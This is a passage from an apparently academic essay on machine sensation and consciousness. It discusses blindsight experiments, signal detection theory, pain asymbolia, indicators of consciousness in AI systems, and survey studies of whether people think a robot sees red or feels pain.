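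So one can agree with everything Shoemaker, Chalmers and Lycan say about duplicates and still think the arm feels nothing. A functionalist can say that the arm's states, like those of the robot hand with its pain threshold, do too little of what feelings do in humans. The arm might still feel something if Block is right that function doesn't produce feeling by itself. Something about the material or wiring must then help to produce it, and the arm might have that too.

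Bernhard Nickel, commenting on Lycan's paper, described a machine a little closer to real robots. Its parts stand in several rooms and communicate by radio, and some of them move on tracks. It learns, obeys commands and is more intelligent than Nickel, but he felt no inclination to credit it with feelings. Lycan answered that if the machine worked just as people do inside, it would interact with people as Harry does, and its looks wouldn't matter. His reply deals with the machine's appearance, but most such machines would not work as people do inside. For them, as for the arm, the question is how much of the human role is needed for feeling, and we can't answer that by considering perfect duplicates. Researchers who draw up indicators of consciousness are trying to answer it in other ways.

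### Bob, Alice and Charlene

Schubert, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, approaches that question through "sensory mimics", people who lack one kind of sensation and use equipment to make up for it. Bob has gone completely deaf but wears glasses that display a written account of every sound around him. He answers when people speak, remarks on a noisy motorbike and says that one of his favourite songs is playing. Alice is blind, and her glasses murmur descriptions of what is in front of her, so she can greet a friend and ask about her new haircut. Charlene was born unable to feel pain. She wears a suit whose sensors report through earbuds where something is harming her and how badly, and she says "Ow, my leg!" so that others know.

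None of them has to be lying, since what they say about their surroundings is true. Glasses that subtitle speech and describe important noises are already on sale. Schubert concludes that people can't tell from behaviour alone whether a particular kind of sensation is present.

The mimics also count against Rapaport's suggestion that a felt quality gives people a choice about how to react. On his view, a driver who sees a red light can decide whether to stop, whereas an unfelt infrared signal that affected the driver would give the driver no choice. But if Bob's glasses display "car horn behind you", he can decide what to do without hearing anything.

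The examples show less about complete absence of feeling. Bob feels nothing when a horn sounds, but he sees the words, and he understands them partly because he used to hear. All three people also miss a great deal. At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, Alice gets two or three words a second, while a camera with 786,432 pixels and 30 frames a second delivers more than 23 million colour triplets a second. No spoken description would let her catch a ball. Schubert himself says she would need touch and her sense of her own movements to get about, and perhaps a beeping signal to help her grasp things. A functionalist can therefore say that the words in Alice's ears don't have the role of sight, so we shouldn't expect them to feel like sight.

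Schubert thinks that Bob hears nothing because the words reach him separately from the sounds they describe. In ordinary sight, he suggests, the brain keeps a model of the surfaces in view, with a colour and brightness at every point, and attaches its labels directly to that model. Someone who recognises a cup can then examine a scratch on its handle. Each sense has its own kind of model. Touch uses a map of the skin with values for pressure, warmth, itch and so on, and hearing uses a scale of pitches with a loudness for each.

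Engineers could build the red-cup robot either way. In one version, a separate vision unit sends the controller only the message "red cup, 40 centimetres ahead". The controller would be in Alice's position, but without her other sensations. In the other version, the controller works with a constantly updated model of the cup's surface, in which every point has a colour and a label linking it to the cup. Schubert thinks the second robot might have visual experiences and the first would not. He also suggests building robots that register damage as something to avoid strongly, but that lack the kind of model that might make damage hurt.

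Schubert's account of pain shows that such a model is far from enough. He proposes that one could represent a headache as six places in the head, with a number at each that changes over time to show how bad the pain is. A spreadsheet could hold the same six changing numbers under the label "headache", and nobody would think it was suffering. Schubert treats his conditions as minimal, and accepts that we could not be confident that even a robot that met them felt anything.

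## What human perception without awareness shows

Schubert's Bob and Alice are fictional, and both need special glasses to make up for a missing sense. Some real people with brain damage seem to need no equipment. They can point to a light or tell an X from an O while insisting that they see nothing there. If they are right about their own experience, unfelt sensory states exist, and the red-cup robot's states might be among them.

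### DB, GY and TN

Each half of the primary visual cortex, the main entry point to the cortex for signals from the eyes, handles the opposite side of the visual field. A patient known as DB lost the left side of his vision after surgery on the right half. In experiments published in 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues flashed lights in the blind area and asked DB to guess where they were. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, his eye movements were only weakly accurate, but when he reached out a finger he came close to the target, especially if it was large. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. Weiskrantz called this blindsight. Signals from the eyes probably reach other parts of the brain by smaller pathways that bypass the damage.

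The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex in a road accident when he was eight. In 1997 Robert Kentridge and colleagues flashed a black disc during one of two short intervals, and GY had to say which. In parts of his blind field he chose correctly far more often than chance, though he hardly ever reported being aware of the disc. In some other tests he could tell almost without error which way a target was moving.

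Both men still had half of their ordinary vision, but TN did not, because strokes had destroyed his primary visual cortex on both sides. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he walked down a corridor unaided and steered round the obstacles they had placed there.

All three patients have functional sensory states, since objects cause the states and the patients use them. The dispute is about whether the patients also feel something they fail to report.

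### How an observer can see a light and deny it

Suppose someone is watching for a faint light. Their visual system is active even when there is no light, and the amount of activity varies from moment to moment. We can set the average activity without a light at 0 and use the standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) as the unit. With the light on, the activity varies just as much, but around an average of 1. The distance between the two averages, here 1, is the observer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime".

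To answer yes or no, the observer needs a criterion, a level of activity above which they will say that they saw the light. A cautious observer might set it at 2. If Z is a random quantity with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

probability of "yes" with the light on = P(Z > 2 − 1) ≈ 16%

probability of "yes" with no light = P(Z > 2) ≈ 2%

Now suppose that the light comes on in one of two intervals and the observer has to pick one. They can simply choose the interval with more activity, which takes no criterion. The difference between the two intervals averages 1. Because both vary, the standard deviation of the difference is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. The observer is right whenever the difference is above zero:

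probability of a correct choice = P(Z < 1/√2) = P(Z < 0.71) ≈ 76%

The observer denies seeing the light on 84 per cent of the trials that contain it, but picks the right interval 76 per cent of the time. The same signal produces both results. Someone who says they saw nothing and then guesses well may have perceived the thing unconsciously, or may have had a weak experience and been cautious about reporting it. Phillips and Block call this the "problem of the criterion".

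The calculation itself doesn't mention experience. A camera with the same noise and the same threshold would produce the same percentages.

### Phillips on faint vision

Ian Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that blindsight patients are cautious observers of this kind. He thinks they consciously see things in the "blind" field, but so poorly and strangely that they don't call it seeing.

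Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured GY's criterion in 1998. It was about neutral in a forced choice, halfway between the average signals with and without a target. It was about 2 standard deviations above neutral when he had to say yes or no. An observer with a d′ of 1 and a criterion that strict would report only 7 per cent of targets.

What GY reported also depended on how the question was worded. In 2001 Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked him to press a button when he saw a white spot, and he hardly ever pressed it for spots in his blind field. When they asked him to press it if he was aware of something, he responded to the same spots over large parts of that field. In one condition of Kentridge's experiment, GY knew where the disc would appear. At two of the places he picked the right interval on 98 and 97 per cent of trials, reported awareness on 65 and 62 per cent, and said he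 was "seeing a lot". These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that his damage had abolished all visual experience.

An experiment by Persaud and Cowey (2008) seems to favour the usual view of blindsight. They asked GY to choose the area where a patch of stripes had *not* appeared. In his sighted field, he did better as the contrast increased. In his blind field, at high contrast, he wrongly chose the patch's location 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as when they asked him where it was (64 per cent). The patch influenced his choices, but he could not follow the instruction to choose the other area.

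Phillips suggests that GY kept choosing whichever area gave the stronger impression, and meant to switch only if he definitely saw the patch. With a strict criterion for seeing, he would rarely have switched. That would be an odd way to follow a simple instruction, but Phillips is right that the usual view also leaves something unexplained. GY was choosing slowly and deliberately, and calling the information unconscious doesn't explain why he could use it to choose a location but not to avoid one.

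### Michel and Lau's reply

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau accept that patients have some experience of some stimuli, especially fast, high-contrast ones, but they think Phillips's account fails for faint, still or slow stimuli. In a 2011 study, Persaud, Lau and colleagues weakened the stimuli in the good field of the blindsight patient GY until he discriminated equally well in both fields. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials in the good field and 3 per cent in the blind one. For caution alone to cause that gap, his criterion for reporting awareness would have had to be about 1.7 standard deviations stricter in the blind field than in the good one during the same experiment. Michel and Lau cite evidence that people with normal vision cannot vary their criterion nearly that much.

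GY also bet money on his blind-field answers as often as on the others, so he was not simply cautious about that side. But his high bets matched his correct answers less well in the blind field. He seemed to know that he generally did well but not which answers were correct.

Phillips answers that equal scores don't imply the same experience. A colour-blind driver can identify a red traffic light by its position as accurately as someone who sees the colour. GY might likewise have a different experience in each field, one of which he is reluctant to call seeing.

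This would help only if the odd experiences carried the information GY used. Someone vaguely aware that something happened on the right still can't tell from that whether it was an X or an O. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested the patient SL on features such as colour and motion. Phillips cites her reports of awareness to support his view, but Michel and Lau point out that she performed at chance in four of the five tasks while reporting awareness more than half of the time, so whatever she was aware of did not help her answer.

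Azzopardi and Cowey also got a result that a strict criterion can't explain by itself. Because d′ doesn't depend on where the criterion is, yes-or-no tests and forced choices should give the same d′ after correcting for the √2 in the calculation above. GY's values matched for moving targets, but he was more sensitive to still targets in the forced choice. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same mismatch in two macaques with damage on one side of the brain, and only for stimuli on the affected side.

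A criterion that varies between trials could produce such a mismatch. Suppose the cautious observer's criterion has a standard deviation of 1 around its average of 2. The observer then says yes to 24 per cent of the lights and 8 per cent of the blanks, so the d′ calculated from those figures is 0.71 instead of 1. Forced-choice accuracy stays at 76 per cent. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested this explanation themselves, and Phillips adopts it.

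Michel and Lau ask why GY's criterion should be unstable only for still targets. They propose that people normally say yes when they have an experience, which keeps the criterion steady, and that GY has no experience of still targets to guide him. On their account, activity in the visual system has to pass a perceptual criterion before the person experiences anything, and a separate response criterion determines only what the person says. They note that brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but people don't constantly have faint experiences of elephants.

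Phillips considers the second criterion unnecessary. But some illusions very probably change what people perceive, even though they appear in the statistics as a change of criterion. In one of them, sounds change how many flashes a person sees. A strict criterion in the data can therefore mean either that GY was reluctant to report a faint experience or that he had none, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

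### Masked stripes and bets

Experimenters can make a picture hard for healthy people to see by masking it, or flashing other patterns just before and after it. Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, used masks to look for something like blindsight in nine people with normal or corrected sight. They first surveyed people in the field informally, and 94 per cent of those who replied believed in subliminal perception, but 64 per cent thought nobody had demonstrated it convincingly.

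Each trial had two intervals. In one, a patch of stripes, tilted left or right, appeared for a few hundredths of a second between masks, and in the other the screen was blank between the masks. Participants judged the tilt in both intervals, though they could only guess in the blank one, and bet on the judgement they were more confident about. Because they compared two judgements instead of rating one, caution in reporting could not affect the result much.

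If people could judge the tilt of the stripes without any awareness, then at some contrast level they should have judged it correctly more than half of the time but bet at chance. Peters and Lau found no such level. As soon as people's tilt judgements beat chance, so did their bets. When people were right about the tilt 75 per cent of the time, they bet on the interval with the stripes about 69 per cent of the time. This small gap need not reflect a lack of awareness, because a computer model that made the best possible use of its information had the same gap. The bets were less accurate because a bet compares two noisy signals, while a tilt judgement depends on only one.

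The nine participants gave thousands of answers each, but the evidence against unawareness is less decisive than that suggests. When Peters and Lau added noise to the model's bets to simulate a lack of awareness, the model fitted people's choices only slightly worse. A participant might also notice a flicker in one interval and bet on it without experiencing the tilt. Michel calls this problem with the method the "criterion content fallacy" in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*.

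Newer tests therefore put something visible in both intervals and vary only the feature in question. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* (2024) reports one such test, which used pairs of slightly misaligned lines. When the lines appeared for about a thousandth of a second without a mask, some results suggested that people could tell the direction of the misalignment without being aware of it. The results with masks were inconclusive.

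Lau co-wrote both the masking study and the defence of blindsight, and the two are compatible. If healthy people can't discriminate without awareness, GY's apparent ability to do so is even more striking.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work suggests that the border between seen and unseen is gradual. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) reports five studies of whether people notice an unexpected object while busy with another task. Those who said they had noticed nothing could still, as a group, guess the object's location, colour and shape better than chance, and participants were biased towards saying they hadn't noticed.

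Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested eight people with damage to the brain's main visual pathway. All eight reported at least a few sights or sensations in the blind field. One could "sense there was movement" but saw nothing. Four reported something on more than a tenth of trials, and in all four the pupils, blinks or tiny eye movements also responded to the pictures. Only one of the other four, who rarely reported anything, showed such responses. This supports the idea that asking people only whether they see something misses much of what they experience. We can't infer much about GY's unusual skill from this study, because the team could measure how accurately people judged the target's orientation in the blind field for only two participants, who both noticed nearly every target.

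Letting patients grade how clearly they see can also weaken the evidence for blindsight. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, first reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in the patient GR, then concluded from her graded answers that she had poor conscious vision. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) cites studies in which blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose between four levels of clarity instead of "seen" and "not seen", though it does not rule blindsight out. Yet *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* (2026) treats unconscious perception as well supported, citing TN's walk as an example. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *New methods, old questions*, find that researchers still disagree about whether a correct forced choice is itself a sign of awareness.

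That disagreement resurfaced in January 2026 on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, he questions Michel and Lau's practice of comparing conscious and unconscious perception only where people discriminate equally well. Someone who wants to know whether height helps at basketball shouldn't compare players with equally long bones, because height is mostly bone length. Similarly, being able to discriminate might be part of being conscious. According to global workspace theory, for instance, a state is conscious if it is widely available for uses like speech, memory and planning, and discrimination may be one of those uses.

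Michel answered in the comments that awareness and discrimination can diverge widely, since people can perform very badly with awareness and very well without it. Lau thought that anyone who includes discrimination in the definition of consciousness is actually studying perception.

If discriminating well is part of what consciousness is, the robot arm's skill with cups is some evidence that it feels something, but if Lau is right, the skill alone is no evidence. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that researchers should assume that perception is conscious until someone shows otherwise. That may be a sensible rule for people, but nobody would apply it to a camera merely because it performed better than chance.

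The experiments show that GY could do far more with some stimuli than his reported experience of them would suggest, but they don't prove that he felt nothing at all.

### Why unfelt pain is harder to accept

Many people who accept unfelt seeing are reluctant to accept unfelt pain. Seeing a cup involves getting something right about the cup, and others can check this without knowing what the person feels. Pain has no outside object that plays the same part. Someone can feel phantom pain in a missing foot, for example. If a soldier doesn't notice a wound until the battle is over, many philosophers would say that the wound was there all along but the pain was not, though surveys suggest that ordinary speakers are more willing to accept unfelt pain. A patient under general anaesthetic may respond to the scalpel with a faster pulse, and doctors call this unfelt response nociception, not pain.

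Pain asymbolia, in which people say that they feel pain but don't seem to mind it, is the nearest medical condition to unfelt pain. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who had developed it after brain damage that included the insula in every case. The patients had no basic loss of sensation, but they did not pull away from painful stimuli or show a normal emotional response, and they failed to learn to protect themselves.

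The philosophers Nikola Grahek and Colin Klein both hold that asymbolics feel something. Grahek took their cases to show that pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, which normally occur together. Klein has argued instead that asymbolics have stopped caring about their bodies in general, which would also explain why Berthier's patients didn't react to threats.

In 1999 Markus Ploner and colleagues described the opposite case, a man who could not feel ordinary pain in his left hand after a stroke. When they heated the hand strongly with a laser, he reported a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He wanted it to stop, but would not call it hot, burning or painful. He too felt something, so neither case is a pain equivalent of what DB seemed to have.

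The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum, who have designed a model of a conscious machine, compare robots to people with asymbolia, since a robot could have all the information about an injury without the agony. The comparison is a useful reminder that knowing about damage is different from suffering from it, but it doesn't fit the robot hand that Qiu and colleagues built. People with asymbolia feel the pain but don't pull away, whereas the hand pulls away and there is no evidence that it feels anything.

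Dennett used similar medical facts in "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain" (1978). He thought the obstacle lay in people's idea of pain, not in computers. People believe that pain is awful by nature and that nobody can be wrong about being in pain. Some patients on morphine, however, say that they still have pain but it no longer bothers them. If they are right, pain isn't always awful, so the two beliefs can't both be true.

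Dennett also discussed curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles. Doctors in the 1940s used it in operations as if it were an anaesthetic, and patients who had lain still complained afterwards that they had felt everything. He then asked about a drug that paralysed people and also erased their memory of the operation. Few people would volunteer to be given it, even though no patient would complain afterwards.

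Dennett concluded that no computer could feel pain because nothing could satisfy every belief people hold about it. Scientists might one day develop a good theory of pain and give up some of those beliefs, and engineers could then build a robot that fitted the theory. He thought considerate people would not kick such a robot. His examples show that ordinary beliefs about pain conflict, but not that all of them are equally dispensable. Most people would give up the belief that reports of pain are infallible long before they accepted that a pain could hurt nobody.

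### Looking inside the robot

Since both people and robots can discriminate without clear evidence of feeling, researchers have looked for differences in how felt and unfelt processing work. In "Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues collected 14 such differences from scientific theories of consciousness. They developed the method further in "Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems" (2025). They ask what each theory says a system must do internally to be conscious, then check whether a given machine does it. The more of these indicators a machine has, the stronger a candidate it is for consciousness. They look at a machine's internal workings because it can learn to imitate the behaviour of conscious people. Their working hypothesis is that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which Searle, Seth and Tononi would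 all reject.

Several of the theories draw on research about blindsight or masking, and half of the indicators concern perception fairly directly. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks people see something consciously only when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, and he explains blindsight by the loss of this feedback to the primary visual cortex. Lau thinks the brain must also judge that a sensory signal is a reliable sign of the world and not just noise, which is close to the perceptual criterion in his reply to Phillips.

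| Indicator | What it requires | The red-cup robot |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Perception passes its results back through its own processing | No, if it goes once from edges to groups to "cup" |
| Organised scenes | Perception yields a unified scene of objects in their places | Partly, in its map of the bench |
| Top-down or noisy perception | Expectations or random activity can shape what the system perceives | Yes, since the camera is noisy |
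| Monitoring | Something separates reliable perceptions from noise | Partly, when touch makes it doubt the camera |
| Quality space | Similar things get similar codes, each using few active units | Half, since similar colours get similar triplets but every triplet uses all three numbers |
| Predictive coding | Perception predicts its input and passes on the errors | No |
| Embodiment | The system models how its own movements change its input | Only if it predicts how the cup's image will grow as the arm approaches |

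The basic arm does modestly, and it does no better on most of the other seven indicators, four of which come from global workspace theory. Every program in the arm can use the label "cup", but the theory also requires a bottleneck that admits only a little information at a time, so that information has to compete to get in. The arm handles so little information that none of it has to compete.

An engineer could add much of what is missing. The recognition program could feed its first guess back to the edge-finder, a second program could estimate how reliable each frame is, and a third could predict the next frame. This might take a few thousand lines of code. In 2007 Michael Herzog and colleagues objected that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that some networks with fewer than ten neurons are conscious. Defenders of these theories can reply that features like these must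 also be rich enough, but no theory yet specifies how rich.

The evidence behind the theories raises a second difficulty. Researchers found these differences by comparing what happens when people see a stimulus with what happens when they say they don't. If Phillips is right, some of those comparisons were between clear experiences and faint ones, and a feature that makes an experience clearer need not be what makes a state felt at all.

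The arm also recognises the cup, remembers where it is and reaches for it without a prompt, whereas GY usually guesses when somebody asks him to. TN's walk suggests that people with blindsight don't always need prompting, and Phillips thinks caution could explain why they usually do. In healthy people, sight that works as well as the arm's comes with conscious experience, so blindsight is a poor guide to what the arm's success involves.

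The main limit of these experiments is that everyone in them was conscious. GY heard the question, understood it and chose an answer, whatever he felt when the disc appeared. His case may show that a sensory state can function without being felt in someone who feels other things. It can't show that a system that never feels anything has sensory states, unless what makes GY's state sensory is independent of the rest of his mind. Dretske and Rosenthal could argue that it is, because they identify sensory states by what those states represent or allow a creature to tell apart. Searle could reply that GY's state counts as sensory only because it belongs to someone who can be conscious.

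The same limit applies to the indicators. Feedback may make the difference between a seen disc and an unseen one only in a brain that is already awake. Without some idea of what being awake adds, building the same feedback into the arm would tell us little about whether the arm feels anything. A functionalist will say that being awake adds only more processing, which engineers could also build.

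## Do people mean it literally when they say a robot sees?

Searle and the functionalists disagree about what makes a state sensory, but both sides state their views in everyday words. Harnad treats "sensing" as another word for "feeling", and Ziff thought that "feels tired" applies literally only to living things. Neither surveyed people outside philosophy, but other philosophers have done so since about 2008. Several of their surveys concern a robot much like the one on the workbench.

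### Jimmy, Timmy and the red box

For *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010), the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery gave people a short story about Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Jimmy is in a room with a blue, a red and a green box, and puts the red one in front of the door when instructed. The researchers then asked, "Did Jimmy see red?" In another version, the red box gives Jimmy an electric shock and the robot doesn't try to move it again. For this version, they asked, "Did Jimmy feel pain?" Other participants read the same stories about Timmy, an ordinary undergraduate. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

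Sytsma and Machery wanted to test a common claim among philosophers, that seeing red and being in pain have a felt quality obvious to anyone who has been in those states. If the claim is true, people without philosophical training should treat the two states alike, and anyone who thinks a simple robot feels nothing should deny that it sees red or is in pain. The robot, Jimmy, and the human, Timmy, behave the same way, so a difference in behaviour couldn't explain why people said that only one of them was in a given state.

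| Average answer (number of people) | Saw red | Felt pain |
|---|---|---|
| Non-philosophers on Timmy | 5.98 (55) | 6.15 (62) |
| Non-philosophers on Jimmy | 5.15 (52) | 2.54 (59) |
| Philosophers on Timmy | 5.90 (92) | 6.44 (84) |
| Philosophers on Jimmy | 3.48 (96) | 2.02 (100) |

On average, non-philosophers thought that the robot, Jimmy, saw red but did not feel pain. Their average ratings for the two states differed by 2.61 points, about 1.4 times the typical spread of the answers. (Sytsma and Machery give this effect size as 0.87, but their averages and spreads yield 1.36.) Philosophers denied Jimmy both states, though their average of 3.48 for seeing red is closer to "not sure" than to "clearly no".

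Sytsma and Machery classed participants as philosophers if they had an undergraduate major or some graduate training in philosophy. Participants took the survey on a website about intuitions concerning mental states, so they were probably more interested in such questions than most people. Sytsma and Machery excluded 68 of the 671 participants, some for taking "see red" to mean "get angry".

The main result has held up well. Brian Talbot objected that people might have answered too quickly for their answers to bear on philosophy. Sytsma and Machery replied with three more studies, this time asking whether Jimmy saw blue. In one, they also gave people three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and those who did well were no less likely to say that Jimmy saw blue. In another, they printed the story so badly that people had to read it slowly, and most still said that he saw blue. Wyrwa (2022),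 in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, adds that a replication project chose the original study as one of 40 to repeat. Laypeople were again more willing than philosophers to say that Jimmy saw red.

In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extended the test across cultures and also asked whether Jimmy was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". They hoped that "experiencing" would make people think of feeling even if "seeing" did not. People still tended to credit Jimmy with red and not with pain. This is weaker support than it looks, because Sytsma and Machery had doubted the value of asking about experience in 2010. They noted that in everyday English an experience is usually a significant encounter, such as meeting a bear in the woods.

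### Bananas and isoamyl acetate

Sytsma and Machery first explained their results by suggesting that people deny robots any state that is pleasant or unpleasant, such as pain, but not neutral states, such as seeing red. To test this, they asked non-philosophers about anger and smells. Jimmy averaged 3.06 for feeling anger and 3.89 for smelling banana, which is close to "not sure". In a later classroom survey, the robot averaged 4.11 for banana, 4.15 for vomit and 5.31 for isoamyl acetate, a chemical few people have heard of. The higher score for isoamyl acetate seemed to fit the explanation, since people have no reason to think of an unfamiliar smell as pleasant or unpleasant.

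But isoamyl acetate is the chemical mainly responsible for the smell of bananas. The participants were more willing to say that the robot smelled the chemical than that it smelled the fruit, and the chemical's name may have made them think of a gas detector. Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan came to a similar view after two experiments on smells and emotions. They found that people's answers about a simple robot depended on what people assumed about its functions, not on whether the state was pleasant.

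Sytsma later gave up the explanation too. He now thinks most people believe colours are in objects and pains are in injured parts of the body, whether or not anybody notices them. On this view, people would say there was red on the box for Jimmy to see, but no pain in its arm to feel.

Surveys on unfelt pain are consistent with this. One described an injured patient who became absorbed in a conversation or a film and later reported having been unaware of any pain. People tended to say that the pain had been there all along. From a later series of surveys, Kevin Reuter and Sytsma concluded in "Unfelt Pain" (2020) that ordinary speakers think such pains are possible and quite common. These speakers' views don't support Reid, who held that an unfelt sensation does not exist.

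The new explanation is still incomplete, because an electric shock can damage a robot's arm as well as a student's. If pain is in the damaged part, people need another reason to think there is none in damaged metal. One obvious reason would be that they think the robot can't feel anything.

### Did they mean only that Jimmy detected it?

Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that people had said the robot Jimmy saw red because the survey gave them no other way to say that it had picked out the right box. They think that a fast mental process inclines people to attribute a mind to anything that has a face or moves in a lifelike way, but that slower reflection can overrule this inclination. They expected that people would, on reflection, deny that robots have mental states in general, including seeing.

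A 2014 study changed the colour to green and let people choose from a list of statements, including that Jimmy "detected green", "saw green", "located the green box" and "identified the green box". Only 7 of 25 people (28 per cent) agreed that Jimmy saw green, compared with 16 of 28 (57 per cent) who agreed that Timmy did.

The second figure is odd, as Sytsma points out in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*. Timmy is a normal student who has just moved a green box, yet 12 of the 28 did not agree that he saw green, and only half agreed that he detected it. Sytsma suspected that something about the list discouraged people from agreeing. "Saw green" reads strangely next to "located the green box". "Detected" also came first, so people who took "detected" and "saw" to mean the same may have chosen only "detected". He ran the study four more times with a blue box, changing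 the list as he went.

| List of statements | Agreed that Jimmy saw |
|---|---|
| Fiala and colleagues: "saw green" | 28% |
| Sytsma: "saw blue", in the same order | 42% |
| "Saw the blue box" | 55% |
| "Saw the blue box", moved to the top | At least 57% |
| The same, without "detected" | 69% |

(One can work out the last three figures from Sytsma's significance tests.)

So the list seems to have lowered the original 28 per cent. But the highest figure comes from the list without "detected", and Fiala and colleagues had complained that people lacked words like that. As Sytsma notes, people could still choose "located" or "identified", but the lists that include "detected" are a fairer test of the complaint. With those lists, fewer than half agreed that Jimmy "saw green" or "saw blue", while a modest majority agreed that Jimmy "saw the blue box".

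The objection also supposes that "see" has a thin sense, picking something out by sight, and a rich sense that includes how the thing looks. People who said that Jimmy saw the box may have meant only the thin one. Sytsma himself thinks that people treat "see" and "detect" as synonyms in stories like this, but he can reply that if they do so for Timmy as well, the stories provide no evidence that ordinary speakers have a richer sense of the word. He adds that people explaining their answers in the original study didn't tend to say they meant only to note the robot's information processing.

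On either account, the people who said that Jimmy saw the box could have meant it literally, since the thin sense of "see" applies to people too. None of the questions tested whether they meant "saw" only by analogy.

### What the questions measure

Anthony Peressini thought that the question of whether a robot sees red makes sense to people only if they already believe the robot can have experiences. In the study for *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2014), he therefore began with instructions that described human beings as "experiencers", who have an inner life, and thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines as things without one. He concluded from the results that ordinary people do have an idea of felt quality, though they think of it as something physical. Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, defends the earlier conclusion against him.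 Peressini's instructions are a problem because, as Wyrwa points out, people's ability to apply the idea of an experiencer just after learning it doesn't show that they had it before.

Wyrwa thinks the studies of Jimmy have a deeper fault. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't share the philosophers' concept of felt quality, but he argues that to test for a concept, researchers need to know which answers would reveal it. Philosophers apply the concept of felt quality to sights, sounds, pains, emotions, mental images and perhaps thoughts, but most of the experiments asked about only one or two of these. Seeing red and feeling pain also have other things in common, for example that both happen without effort and can carry information that matters for survival. Even if people had treated the two states alike, researchers couldn't have told which common feature was responsible.

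He proposes a much larger set of stories, some about creatures that experts would say have felt states of every kind and others about creatures they would say have only unfelt mental states. If laypeople sorted all the stories as the experts did, they would probably have the concept.

That is a sensible way to show that people have a concept, but it may take less to show that they lack one. Wyrwa says that someone who calls an apple a mammal clearly lacks the concept of a mammal. Sytsma could similarly argue that someone who says a robot sees red but doesn't feel pain isn't sorting states by whether they are felt. Wyrwa answers that nobody has shown that "seeing red" names a felt state in ordinary English, or even in philosophy when a philosopher doesn't say so. This is the ambiguity objection again, and it is a more serious problem than the small number of cases. Responses to Jimmy's story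 show how people apply the words "see red" and "feel pain" to a robot, but not whether they also think of red as having a felt quality.

### Silicon duplicates

Jimmy's simplicity may not be the only reason people denied that the robot feels pain. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose asked people about imaginary robots of silicon and steel with exactly the same tendencies to behave as familiar living beings. People largely denied that these robots would have the sensations they attributed to the living beings. So at least some of the reluctance seems to concern what the robot is made of, or that somebody made it, rather than how little it can do. Most of these participants would be hard to persuade of Lycan's view that the android Harry's behaviour is good evidence of his pain.

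McLaughlin and Rose insist on using mental words literally, and hold that the robots of their day have no minds. They also distinguish two uses of "artificial". Artificial lighting is real lighting, but an artificial flower isn't a flower. The answers about Jimmy suggest that many people regard a robot's sight as real, like artificial lighting, but not its pain.

### Speaking as if

People often use mental words for things they don't believe have minds. Someone can say that Donald Duck thinks the chipmunks want his pancakes while knowing that Donald Duck doesn't really think anything. People might be speaking in the same way when they say that a robot sees a cup.

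Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three household robots. One was little more than a column with an arm, one was a small humanoid, and one looked very much like a woman. Each participant read about ten actions, such as making coffee or ironing, and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give.

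Kopecka and Such then sorted the 1,800 explanations. They judged that 64 per cent of the explanations for the least human-looking robot ascribed a mental capacity to it, compared with 72 per cent for the small humanoid and 74 per cent for the most human-looking one. Some participants used the language of the senses ("It saw creases in the fabric"), and some used the language of machines, such as a sensor being triggered. Sensor language was significantly more common for the least human-looking robot than for the other two. Participants mentioned feelings in only four explanations.

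Explanations rarely mentioned feelings, which agrees with the answers about Jimmy. The high percentages need to be read more cautiously, because Kopecka and Such also counted explanations without any mental word, such as "The fridge was empty" for perception and "To keep the plant healthy" for desire. People might give either explanation for a machine they thought had no mind.

In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish speakers directly what they believed. Participants chose among three positions, first about today's robots and then about robots in principle.

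| Do robots have thoughts and intentions? | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, or they can have them | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| Don't know | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| No, or they cannot have them | 71.2% | 51.5% |

The participants then rated 15 statements about thinking and consciousness and chose again for robots in principle. Of the 66, 60 gave the same answer as before. Thellman and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that the answers expressed beliefs, since people can easily change an assumption they adopted only for convenience.

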